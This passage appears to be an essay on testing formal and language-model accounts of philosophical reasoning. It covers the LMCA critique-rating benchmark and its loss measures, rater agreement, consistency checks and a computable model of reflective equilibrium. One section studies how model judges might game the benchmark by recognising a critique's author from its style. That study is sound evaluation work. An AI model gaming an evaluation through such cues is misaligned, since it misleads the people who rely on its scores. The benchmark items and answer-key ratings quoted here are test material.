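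Cooper and colleagues' general evidence is that philosophers have settled few big debates, yet both sides often accept that the same arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. But an argument can be important without succeeding. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers will readily agree that the two-boxers' argument is important, but they must think it doesn't support taking both boxes well enough, or they would take both. Cooper and colleagues accept that ratings can't avoid such disputes entirely. If a text depends on one-boxing and the critique simply denies that one should one-box, the rater has to take a side.

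*The Counterexample Game* (2026) offers some independent support from counterexamples, the kind of argument Gettier used. Language models looked for a counterexample to an analysis of a concept, repaired the analysis, and repeated the process. The paper acknowledges that well-trained people can disagree about what makes a good counterexample, but reports "significant convergence" among both humans and models. More rounds made the analyses longer but not necessarily better.

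### What the raters rate

The 2025 version of LMCA has 951 rated critiques of 442 texts. The texts come from sources such as books, magazines, online forums and students' coursework, and cover ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 texts, with 2,140 ratings.

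Raters follow a long rubric and give each critique seven numbers between 0 and 1:

- *centrality*: how much it would hurt the text if the claims under attack were false;
- *strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims;
- *correctness*: how much of what the critique says is true;
- *clarity*: how well a careful reader can pin down what it means;
- *dead weight*: how much of it contributes nothing;
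- *single issue*: whether it sticks to one objection;
- *overall*: how good it is, all things considered.

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how far the critique refutes the whole text. If the product is 0.25, someone who fully believed the text should now be 75% confident in it. The product is more reliable than either number alone. Suppose someone objects that approval voting fails a supposedly vital criterion, but the criterion is not important. You could call this a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one. Raters often differ on the two numbers, but the product should be low either way.

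One text in the dataset concerns the claim that no conclusion about what *ought* to be follows from premises that only say what *is*. The text offers a supposed counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, A, premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and you could accept it while thinking that Bertie should stay single. According to another critique, B, the "ought" is in premise 2, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave A overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, and gave B 0.95, 1 and 1. Someone who thinks there is a better way to get from "is" to "ought" could give the same ratings.

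### Two ways to score a judge

Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, wrongly called critique A excellent. LMCA's *custom weighted loss* is a weighted sum of the differences between the model's ratings and those of Emery Cooper, the main rater. The worst possible loss is 1.

| Rating | Cooper | Opus 4 | Difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
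| Centrality × strength | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 × 0.1 = 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 × 0.05 = 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0 × 0.05 = 0 |
| **Total** | | | **0.73** |

The other two human raters would have losses of only 0.02 and 0.045 against Cooper. If Cooper had given the critique less than 0.5 for clarity, only her clarity and overall ratings would have counted, because her other ratings of a critique she couldn't understand would be unreliable.

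Cooper's correctness rating of 0 for Critique A looks too harsh. Critique A also says that the argument is valid and that it fails to get from "is" to "ought", as does Critique B, which all three raters marked fully correct. A correctness rating of 0.5 for A would reduce Opus 4's loss only to 0.68, so the slip hardly matters here, though it does occur in a showcase example.

The *weighted pairwise ranking error* measures only whether a model ranks two critiques of the same text in the same order as the expert. The model's loss is the gap between the expert's two ratings if it reverses the order, and half that gap if it ties them. Cooper's overall ratings of A and B are 0 and 1, so a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.8 loses 1, and one that gives both 0.9 loses 0.5. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.95 loses nothing, even though it rates a worthless critique highly. The final score averages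 the losses within each text and then across texts.

Squared error, a more familiar measure, rewards hedging. Suppose every expert rating were 0 or 1 and a model picked the right one 80% of the time. Its average squared error would be 0.20 if it answered 0 or 1, but about 0.16 if it answered 0.17 or 0.83, even though its choices would be no more accurate. On LMCA, only a few of the best models in 2025 had a lower squared error on the overall rating than they would have had by always giving the dataset's average, a little over 0.3. Always giving the average is a trivial baseline, like rejecting every proposed theory in the historical test.

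The public leaderboard now uses a simpler score. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale. If the experts rate three critiques 0, 0.4 and 0.8 and an account rates them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation is perfect, although the account gives the worthless critique a middling rating.

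### Six raters and 52 critiques

To find out how far people agree, Cooper and colleagues chose 52 critiques of 19 texts at random from the dataset. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing one another's ratings. They then discussed their disagreements in writing and in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours. They agreed to change a rating only in response to a point about the critique itself, not merely because others disagreed.

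The raters' initial ratings had losses between 0.081 and 0.127 against the average of everyone's final ratings. Their final ratings had losses between 0.058 and 0.069. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a loss of 0.169.

This comparison favours the humans, because each person's own ratings form part of the average and GPT-5's don't. Scoring one person against another is fairer. On the 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper had rated, Oesterheld's loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, and GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other raters, on smaller sets, had losses of 0.159 and 0.151, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5. People still agree with one another better than the model agrees with them, but the gap is smaller than the trial suggests.

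Seven hours of discussion might also make people's ratings converge for bad reasons, such as deference to whoever argues best. But Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before the discussion, without seeing anyone else's, and this alone reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. So a good part of the initial disagreement came from haste. Most of the rest came from reading a text or critique differently, or from expecting different amounts of detail.

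By the end, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. Three stayed large.

- In one, the raters read the material differently and went on finding each other's readings implausible.
- Another concerned an intuition. The text says that lack of money doesn't make anyone less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth. Both face the same limits all their lives, so it seems odd to call only one of them unfree. Cooper gave this 0.35 overall, and the others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.
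- The last concerned a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique says that people have a right to choose where they live. The overall ratings run from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have taken that cost into account.

On the freedom example, the main rater is the outlier. If a model had given Oesterheld's ratings of that critique, its loss against Cooper's ratings would be about 0.40. The example also shows how disagreement about conclusions can affect the ratings. Much of philosophy consists of arguments from imagined cases, and Cooper and colleagues note that people's intuitions about such a case often match their view of the question at issue. They found, though, that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation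 did.

The trial offers only limited evidence that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, as we would expect if this were true, but that was only one of 52 cases. The trial also didn't measure how much the raters disagreed about the texts' conclusions, so we can't tell whether they disagreed less about the arguments. A direct test would be to recruit experts from both sides of a few dozen disputed questions, ask for their verdicts and their ratings of the same objections, and check whether the two sides differ less in their ratings than in their verdicts.

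### How language models score, and how they might cheat

The scores so far are for language models and don't measure any formal account. In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Two small models did no better than random.

Extended "thinking", in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, helped little. It lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are small compared with the uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over. But the basic prompt already asked every model to think step by step. In a small 2026 evaluation in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8's error was 0.050 when it reasoned first and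 0.065 when it had to give a number at once. So some reasoning may well help, even if much more of it didn't help in 2025.

Cooper and colleagues estimate that a judge giving the best possible ratings would score about 85 on the correlation scale, because the experts' own ratings are noisy. In August 2026 they wrote that the best models were still well below that, and loosely estimated that scores would start to level off near the ceiling in about a year. At that time, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on an index that averages LMCA with two other tests, with 73.6 out of an estimated ceiling of 91.

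The answer key has weaknesses, most of which its creators point out. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a high score largely means agreement with one person. Only six people rated critiques for the 2025 version, four of whom co-wrote the paper. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. A panel of Thomists, Marxists and analytic metaphysicians, for example, would be a much harder test of whether experts agree about arguments.

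A judge could also score well just by recognising from the style who wrote each critique, because the model-written ones are disproportionately weak and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Raters couldn't see the source of a critique, but they could often guess it.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested this on a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B. In one set of critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the model gave the model-written ones an average of 0.72 and the human-written ones 0.62. After the researchers trained it on a few hundred expert ratings, it no longer gave any of these critiques 0.9 or more. Its improvement on other critiques persisted when the researchers reworded them, so it wasn't simply memorising phrases. It could still have learned cues that survive rewording, such as a kind of objection that models often raise.

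A formal account that receives only the logical structure of a critique has the advantage that the critique's style can't influence it. It also has a less fair advantage, since the dataset is harder for models than a fresh sample would be. The researchers chose many of the model-written critiques because the best model judges disagreed about them or rated them highly, sometimes wrongly. A formal account that outperformed models on this dataset might therefore not outperform them elsewhere.

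### Scoring the justification of a moral verdict

Researchers who test the moral competence of language models have made a similar proposal. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the subject from 2020 to 2025. All but one scored models on their verdicts about cases, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of paid online workers. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

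Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain complexity, so there is no correct answer to score against. The tester cannot reliably create one by taking a majority vote among experts. Suppose three experts agree that eating meat is wrong if and only if animal suffering matters morally and eating meat causes it. The first expert accepts both conditions, the second accepts only that suffering matters, and the third accepts only that eating meat causes it. A majority then accepts each condition, but a majority also denies that eating meat is wrong, so an answer key made from the majority views contradicts itself.

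They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable. To test justification, they suggest splitting the reasoning into steps and comparing each step with what experts do. Experts would still have to say what a good step is, and deciding which verdicts are acceptable also takes a moral judgment. They also object that nearly every study gives the model a case with the morally relevant facts already picked out, which they compare to doing 99% of the work for it. LMCA has the same limitation, since it supplies the critique and the model only has to rate it.

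*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such a test can measure the wrong thing. The study took arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Twelve models had to supply the conclusion from the premises, or the premises from the conclusion. Their F1 score combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the model gave). The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect.

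Much of the shortfall came from the format of the answers. If the key contains one conclusion and a model lists four, including the right one, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.25, and its F1 is 0.4. In another case, the key had a single conclusion, that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain. Models often split this into two conclusions, and the grader, itself a language model, matched neither and gave them 0. When the researchers told models how many premises to list, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66.

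It is uncertain how much the format lowered the score. Five newer models reached 0.65 to 0.68 when the researchers picked each one's best format afterwards, but with one fixed format for all of them, the average rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. No human philosophers have taken the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be. The grader also agreed only moderately with a human grader. Removing the encyclopedia passage barely hurt the models and sometimes helped them, which suggests that they already knew these arguments.

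### What a formal account would have to output

A tester can apply the LMCA test to a formal account that assigns degrees of confidence, because the rubric ties centrality times strength to a proportional fall in confidence. If the account's confidence in a text falls from 80% to 20% after the critique, it has fallen by three quarters, so the rating is 0.75. The tester has to set the initial confidence, because raters are supposed to imagine someone who found the text compelling and hadn't thought of any objections. An account that already rejects the text has little confidence to lose, and would rate even a decisive critique as useless. Centrality times strength is a better target than the overall rating, which also takes account of insight and good writing.

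*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses a formal theory called QuAD to calculate a numerical strength for each argument in a debate. Every argument starts with a weight of 0.5, and an objection multiplies its target's weight by one minus the objection's own strength. A claim with one unanswered objection therefore falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If someone answers the objection, the objection falls to 0.25, and the claim recovers to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. The paper ranks the arguments by strength and uses the ranking as an answer key for language models, so its results measure how well the models match QuAD, not whether QuAD is right.

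QuAD would do badly on Aunt Dahlia. Critiques A and B are both unanswered objections to the same argument, so each keeps its weight of 0.5. QuAD therefore ties them and loses 0.5 on the pair, the average loss from guessing at random. Adding the reply that premise 1 only reports a belief would separate them by reducing A to 0.25, but the person who added it would have done the philosophical reasoning. Thagard's ECHO has the same weakness, since its verdict depends on what the modeller enters.

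Any account that works on formal input will need a translator, who should not see the expert ratings. Two people should translate each critique independently. If a language model does the translating, the tester has to check how well that model rates the critiques without the account, or she may credit the account with the model's skill.

Expert ratings could at least help to choose between the two versions of the toy account of lying, which differ only in how heavily they count the case of the murderer at the door against "never lie". If experts rate the case as a strong objection, their ratings favour the heavier weighting as a description of how experts reason.

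### Why good ratings may not lead to true conclusions

LMCA also assumes that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on conclusions. Cooper and colleagues support this assumption by observing that people typically reach philosophical conclusions by constructing and considering arguments. That is true, but an account could rate every critique as the experts do and still reach the wrong conclusions.

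An account that rates arguments as experts do might still lack the decisive argument. One given only the objections published by 1962 would not have had Gettier's. In an extension of LMCA that tests the ability to find new objections, Cooper and colleagues ask one model to write a new critique of a text and another to rate it using the rubric, with the existing rated critiques as examples. They say the ratings are fairly accurate, but they don't yet include this test in their scores.

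Ratings of arguments also don't determine how confident someone ends up in a view. Suppose two philosophers agree that an objection should cut confidence in a view by 40%. If one starts at 95%, she ends at 57% and still leans towards the view, while if the other starts at 70%, he ends at 42% and leans against it. This may be why people can agree about arguments and still disagree about conclusions. Their agreement about the objection doesn't show whose initial confidence was right.

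LMCA scores each critique separately, so it doesn't test whether an account can combine several objections correctly. Three independent objections that each cut confidence by 30% leave about a third of it (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), but three wordings of the same objection leave 70%. An account that counted one objection three times could still get full marks.

The rubric also excludes some evidence. A critique saying that most philosophers reject dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, gets a strength of 0 unless it adds an argument. This is sensible if the aim is to test reasoning, but anyone who thinks the majority view among philosophers tends to be right would want to count that view as evidence.

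Raters must also decide how far to follow the debate. One text argues that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally like deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to the person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. Many people find that view intuitive, but it faces serious objections, and those objections have replies. The raters tried to balance the critique's initial appeal against its prospects after further argument, and they didn't always agree on the right balance. If Dai is right that no fixed number of rounds of debate is enough to settle a philosophical argument, a rating reflects only how the critique looked when the rater stopped.

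Finally, experts may share a mistaken idea of what a good objection is. The logical positivists would have agreed that "no observation could bear on this" was a devastating objection to almost any claim in metaphysics, and an account that matched their ratings would have had a nearly perfect score.

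## Consistency and stability under reflection

Experts can share a mistaken idea of what a good objection is, so a tester may want evidence that doesn't depend on them. She can get some by checking the account's answers against one another. The easiest test to pass is consistency among its current answers. It is harder for those answers to survive further reflection, and harder still for the account to select its own method when applied to the question of which method to use.

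### Answers that fit together

Suppose an account assigns a probability of 30% to the claim that eating meat is wrong, and 40% to the claim that eating meat is wrong and fish feel pain. The second claim can't be more likely than the first, because the first is true whenever the second is. In general, P(A and B) can't exceed P(A). So at least one of the two numbers is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing anything about ethics or fish.

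A bookmaker who used these numbers as prices would lose money. You could pay him 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true, and charge him 40 cents for one that pays a dollar if A and B are both true. You would keep at least ten cents, because whenever you owe him a dollar, he owes you one.

Cooper and colleagues, who built the LMCA dataset of rated critiques, also built ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), a dataset of constraints like this one. Language models wrote close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline screened them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 by hand, and their published scores use only those. Each constraint asks for probabilities or an order of preference. Separate copies of a model answer the related questions, so the model can't adjust one answer to suit another. A score of 100 means perfect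 consistency, and in August 2026 the best models were still well below that.

Cooper and colleagues treat a model's inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that people shouldn't, by default, trust its reasoning on them. That seems right, though the inconsistency doesn't show which of the conflicting answers to give up. ACCoRD measures language models, not formal accounts. A formal account that computes all its answers from a single probability distribution can't break the rule about A and B, so if it passes, the tester learns only that the programmers made no mistake. She would learn more from a contradiction found by a theorem prover.

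### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate ones

Consistency would matter more if consistent answers were also more likely to be right. We can't check this in philosophy, which has no answer key, but we can in forecasting, because events eventually settle the questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested several language models on events that happened after the models' training data ended. They took 242 questions from forecasting websites and generated 1,000 from news articles. They used these to build groups of logically related questions, then asked the models each question separately.

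They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its not happening, the profit on their scale is about 0.01. They counted a profit of that size or more as a violation. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but the profit is nearly six times as large because the scale gives more weight to errors near certainty. They measured accuracy by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome.

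The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy for some of the ten checks. A positive number means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What must hold | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| And | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
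| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and no more than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency did predict accuracy, but the strength of the link depended heavily on which check was used. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the link to better models being better at both. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their forecasting errors, so consistency predicted accuracy only somewhat better than general ability did. The study also tested few forecasters, all of which are now old.

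They then tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program took a model's forecasts for related questions, worked out which consistent forecasts a trader would bet on, and reported those instead. The program became more consistent on the checks it used, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

By my arithmetic, a forecaster that assigns 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including Negation, And and Or, without knowing anything about the questions. It fails Conditional, because half of a half is a quarter, and two related checks. On the news questions, those three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy. A tester who wants consistency to be informative should therefore prefer constraints that an evasive account can't easily satisfy.

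In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked each of ten models to produce something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether its output had that property. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more mistakes from a collection of medical errors confirmed by doctors, even allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. Within a single model, however, being more consistent about a concept didn't predict more or fewer mistakes about it. Much of the effect also disappears without one of the tests, in which a model gives a correct answer for incomplete reasons and then judges it. A model that approves of whatever it has written will also look consistent on tests like these, and Mancoridis and Hitzig admit they haven't fully separated this from real consistency. A formal account could have the same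 fault if it checked its conclusions with the rule that produced them.

### Adjusting verdicts and principles until they fit

An account's current answers may be consistent with one another and still not hold up under reflection. The best-known description of reflection in philosophy is reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace it to Nelson Goodman, who used it to explain how rules of inference can be justified. John Rawls named it and brought it into ethics.

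For decades nobody could test the method properly, because nobody had said precisely what it told people to do. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, gave a version that a computer can run. It has these parts:

- The *sentence pool* contains every sentence relevant to the topic, along with its negation.
- The *arguments* are deductively valid and take their premises and conclusions from the pool. Pool and arguments together form a *dialectical structure*, which stays fixed.
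- The *commitments* are the sentences a person currently accepts. They can't include a sentence and its own negation, but they may contain a less obvious contradiction.
- The *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, called its principles. Its content is everything that follows from them.

Any sentence may serve as a principle, and a commitment may be general. This fits Rawls's view that people have considered judgments at every level of generality (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*).

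The model gives each combination of commitments and theory three scores. Each score is 1 − x², where x is a penalty, so small penalties lower a score very little and large ones lower it a lot.

- *Account* is how well the theory fits the commitments. The penalty is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence the theory implies on which the person has no view. Divide the sum by the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.
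- *Systematicity* rewards theories that get a lot from a little. The penalty is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- *Faithfulness* is closeness to the starting point. The penalty is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed, again divided by the number of sentences.

The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one:

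> Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The program begins with the starting commitments and picks the theory that gives the highest Z. It then keeps that theory and picks the commitments that give the highest Z, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. A state is a *full equilibrium* if no other state has a higher Z and the theory implies exactly the commitments.

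### A run with four sentences

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example simple enough to work by hand, and reports where it ends. The pool has four sentences and their negations:

- *Judge*: a judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- *Switch*: a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
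- *Push*: a bystander must not shove a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
- *No Killing*: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

No Killing implies Judge and Push, and that Switch is false. The person starts committed to Judge, Switch and Push, and has no view on No Killing. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

At the first step the program compares theories. The commitments haven't changed yet, so faithfulness is 1 throughout. Four of the candidates score as follows:

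| Principles | Account | Systematicity | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Killing | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Judge, Switch and Push | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| Judge and Switch | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Switch | 0.669 | 1 | 0.818 |

No Killing contradicts one commitment, a penalty of 1, and implies itself, which is not among the commitments, a penalty of 0.3. The penalties total 1.3 out of 4, or 0.325, so its fit with the commitments is 1 − 0.325², or 0.894. The three verdicts together fit better, but No Killing scores higher overall because the verdicts, as a theory, are just a list.

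Next, the program keeps No Killing and searches for better commitments. If the person reverses Switch and accepts No Killing, account rises to 1, faithfulness falls to 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375, and Z rises to 0.994. Later steps don't improve on this, and no other state scores higher, so it is a full equilibrium. The person first thought that one may divert the trolley and now thinks that one must not. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 2008 article on trolley cases is the distant source of the example, changed her mind in the same direction, though most philosophers would still divert the trolley.

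With weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the same person reaches a different final state. A close fit now matters more than economy, so the program chooses the list of three verdicts at the first step. The person adds the denial of No Killing, which follows from Switch, and the run stops with a Z of 0.95. The final state from the previous run would score 0.994 under these weights too, but the program can't reach it, because it changes the theory and the commitments one at a time and changing either alone lowers the score.

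Someone else might start by approving of the killing in all three cases. With the original weights, the program first adopts his three verdicts as principles. It then drops one principle to gain systematicity and the matching commitment to improve the fit, and repeats both steps. He ends up keeping one of his three verdicts, denying No Killing, and having no view on the other two cases. The program breaks ties at random, so which verdict survives is a matter of chance. All three end states score 0.975, and nothing scores higher, so this one starting point leads to three rival full equilibria.

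This odd result has two causes. First, the model gives the maximum systematicity score to any theory with a single principle, however little it implies, a defect that *Trivial Endpoints*, an appendix to a later study of the model, also points out. Second, the pool contains no principle that would explain his verdicts. Adding "always save the greater number", which implies all three verdicts, lets him keep them all and score a perfect 1. The outcome of reflection therefore depended on whether someone had thought to include that principle.

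### How often runs succeed, and whether people converge

Beisbart and colleagues prove that every run stops. There are finitely many states and Z never falls, so the program can't loop. Real inquiry has no such guarantee, because people keep coming up with new arguments. Stopping doesn't count in favor of an account of this kind, since it would stop on any subject, whatever the quality of its verdicts. A tester learns more by adding a sentence to the pool after the run has stopped and seeing how much of the result survives.

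Beisbart and colleagues tested how good the end states are by running 500 random sets of starting commitments through a structure of seven sentences. The end state was the best available in 95% of runs, and 75% of those were full equilibria. When they kept four starting points fixed and varied the weights at random, 88% of runs reached the best state.

Freivogel and Cacean's larger study, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), was less encouraging. It compared four versions of the model over many structures and across the range of weights. Depending on the version, between 33% and 76% of distinct end states were the best available, and the original version did best (*Global Optima and Fixed Points*). Runs found only 14% to 49% of the best states that existed. Two of the versions adjust their views in small steps, as people presumably do, and these got worse at finding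 the best state as the pool grew. Only 5% to 24% of distinct end states were full equilibria (*Full RE States*). Because the results depend so much on the set-up, Freivogel and Cacean draw no general conclusion about which version is better.

In the earlier paper, Freivogel asked whether people who start with different commitments reach the same equilibrium. He generated 13,000 random structures of seven sentences, each with two random sets of starting commitments. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to only one. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27%) it was the same one.

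Complete agreement is a lot to ask of random starting points, so he also counted how often two people's views could be true together. Among the pairs he compared, 7% of starting positions and 31% of end states were compatible, so reflection does bring people closer, though most pairs still contradict each other at the end. When he gave more weight to systematicity, 57% of end states were compatible, which he attributes to the smaller number of theories that score well on it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model in which every individual is sure to reach an equilibrium, and still found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

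Freivogel's last experiment bears on the complaint that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. He took 30 structures and tried all 2,186 possible starting positions in each. In a typical structure, 870 of these positions led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. So most combinations of views are not stable. But in all 30 structures, every sentence appeared in some equilibrium and its negation appeared in another, so any single claim could be reached from some starting position.

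A tester could run the same experiment on any account that accepts starting judgments. She would collect judgments from a few hundred people, apply the account to each person's set, and compare how many pairs of people agree before and after. She should use real people's judgments because Freivogel's starting positions are random selections of abstract sentences with no subject matter, and so may not resemble anyone's views.

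### Methods that recommend themselves

If an account's answers are consistent and stable, the tester can next use it to determine which method people should use for philosophical questions, given descriptions of some rivals. If the answer is the account itself, the account is self-endorsing. The positivists' principle of meaning failed a similar test when it turned out to be meaningless by its own standard. Many formal accounts are too narrow for this test. The toy account of lying, for example, doesn't cover methods.

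David Lewis discussed the idea in his 1971 paper *Immodest Inductive Methods*, which is about rules for learning from experience. You can use such a rule to estimate how accurate various rules are, including the rule itself. Lewis called a rule immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival, and he thought it unreasonable to adopt a rule that isn't immodest. If a consumer magazine tells you that another magazine gives better advice, you can hardly go on trusting the first one completely.

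Lewis applied this to a family of rules that Carnap had described. If you have seen *n* ravens, of which *b* were black, each rule puts the chance that the next one is black at (*b* + λ/2)/(*n* + λ), where λ sets how slowly the rule learns. After one black raven, the chance is two thirds if λ = 2, but if λ = 0 it is already 1, which is absurd after a single bird. On certain assumptions Lewis found that exactly one rule in the family was immodest, which looked like a way to choose among them. Sometimes, however, that rule was the one with λ = 0. He concluded that something was wrong with the assumptions, and suspected the measure of accuracy.

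Whether an account recommends itself can depend on how it measures error. Suppose an account assigns a probability of 0.7 to the claim that lying is always wrong, and rates methods by the distance between the probability they assign and the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Calculated with its own probabilities, the account's expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A method that assigns a probability of 1 has an expected error of only 0.3, so the account recommends that method over itself. If the account squares the distances instead, its own expected error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while the other method's is still 0.3. Every probability other than 0.7 has an expected error higher than 0.21, so the account recommends itself.

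With squared distances, though, an account that gives 20% to the same claim also rates its own number above every other. Every coherent account does this, whatever its confidence, so the test can't distinguish between coherent rivals with the same information. An account may still defer to a method that has more evidence or has done more thinking, which is roughly what a logical inductor does when it trusts its own later prices.

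Some terrible methods also support their own use. Suppose a man always predicts that whatever has usually happened is about to stop, and nearly all his predictions have failed. When you point this out, he applies his method to its own record and concludes that, since it has usually failed, it is about to succeed.

Failing the test seems to count against an account more than passing counts in its favor. Adam Elga's *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010) examines the rule that you should move halfway toward anyone who disagrees with you and who you think is just as likely to be right. Suppose Ann is 90% confident in this rule and meets an equally able philosopher who gives it 10%. Following the rule, she drops to 50%. After another such meeting she is at 30%, so she now thinks that the rule is probably wrong and that she should stand firm in disagreements. Elga argues that a rule like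 this gives incompatible instructions, as a magazine would if it told you to buy one toaster and also to follow a magazine that recommends a different one. He concludes that the rule should apply to every subject except how to respond to disagreement.

That looks like special pleading. Elga replies that the exception isn't arbitrary, because any fundamental rule must support itself or else contradict itself. Other philosophers, such as David Christensen, have defended rules without the exception. On this view, a rule may be correct even though misleading evidence sometimes makes it reasonable to doubt it, just as a thermometer may be reliable on a day when you have good reason to think it's broken. If so, an account that fails the test may still be correct. And if Elga is right, a designer can make a failing account pass by adding one clause, without changing its answers on anything else.

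In practice, the case for reflective equilibrium comes close to relying on the method itself. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that one way to choose the weights in the formal model is to find the values that make its results most plausible and most like what the method's supporters expected. That means adjusting a theory to fit judgments about cases, which is reflective equilibrium. Supporters with different expectations would choose different weights, and each group would find its own version confirmed.

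### People who settle on bad views

The argument for treating stability as evidence is that a false principle will eventually conflict with a judgment someone isn't willing to give up, and reflection should reveal the conflict. The results so far give some reason to doubt this argument. If stability were enough for correctness, then in each of Freivogel's structures every sentence and its negation would both be correct.

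Freivogel answers that reflective equilibrium justifies views without showing that they are true, and that it can justify different views for people in different situations. Two detectives with different evidence, for example, can reasonably suspect different people. He adds that if someone learns that others have reached a different equilibrium, they have a new reason to reconsider. His model leaves this out because its agents never meet. These replies are fair, but they don't help a tester who wants to know whether an account tends to give right answers.

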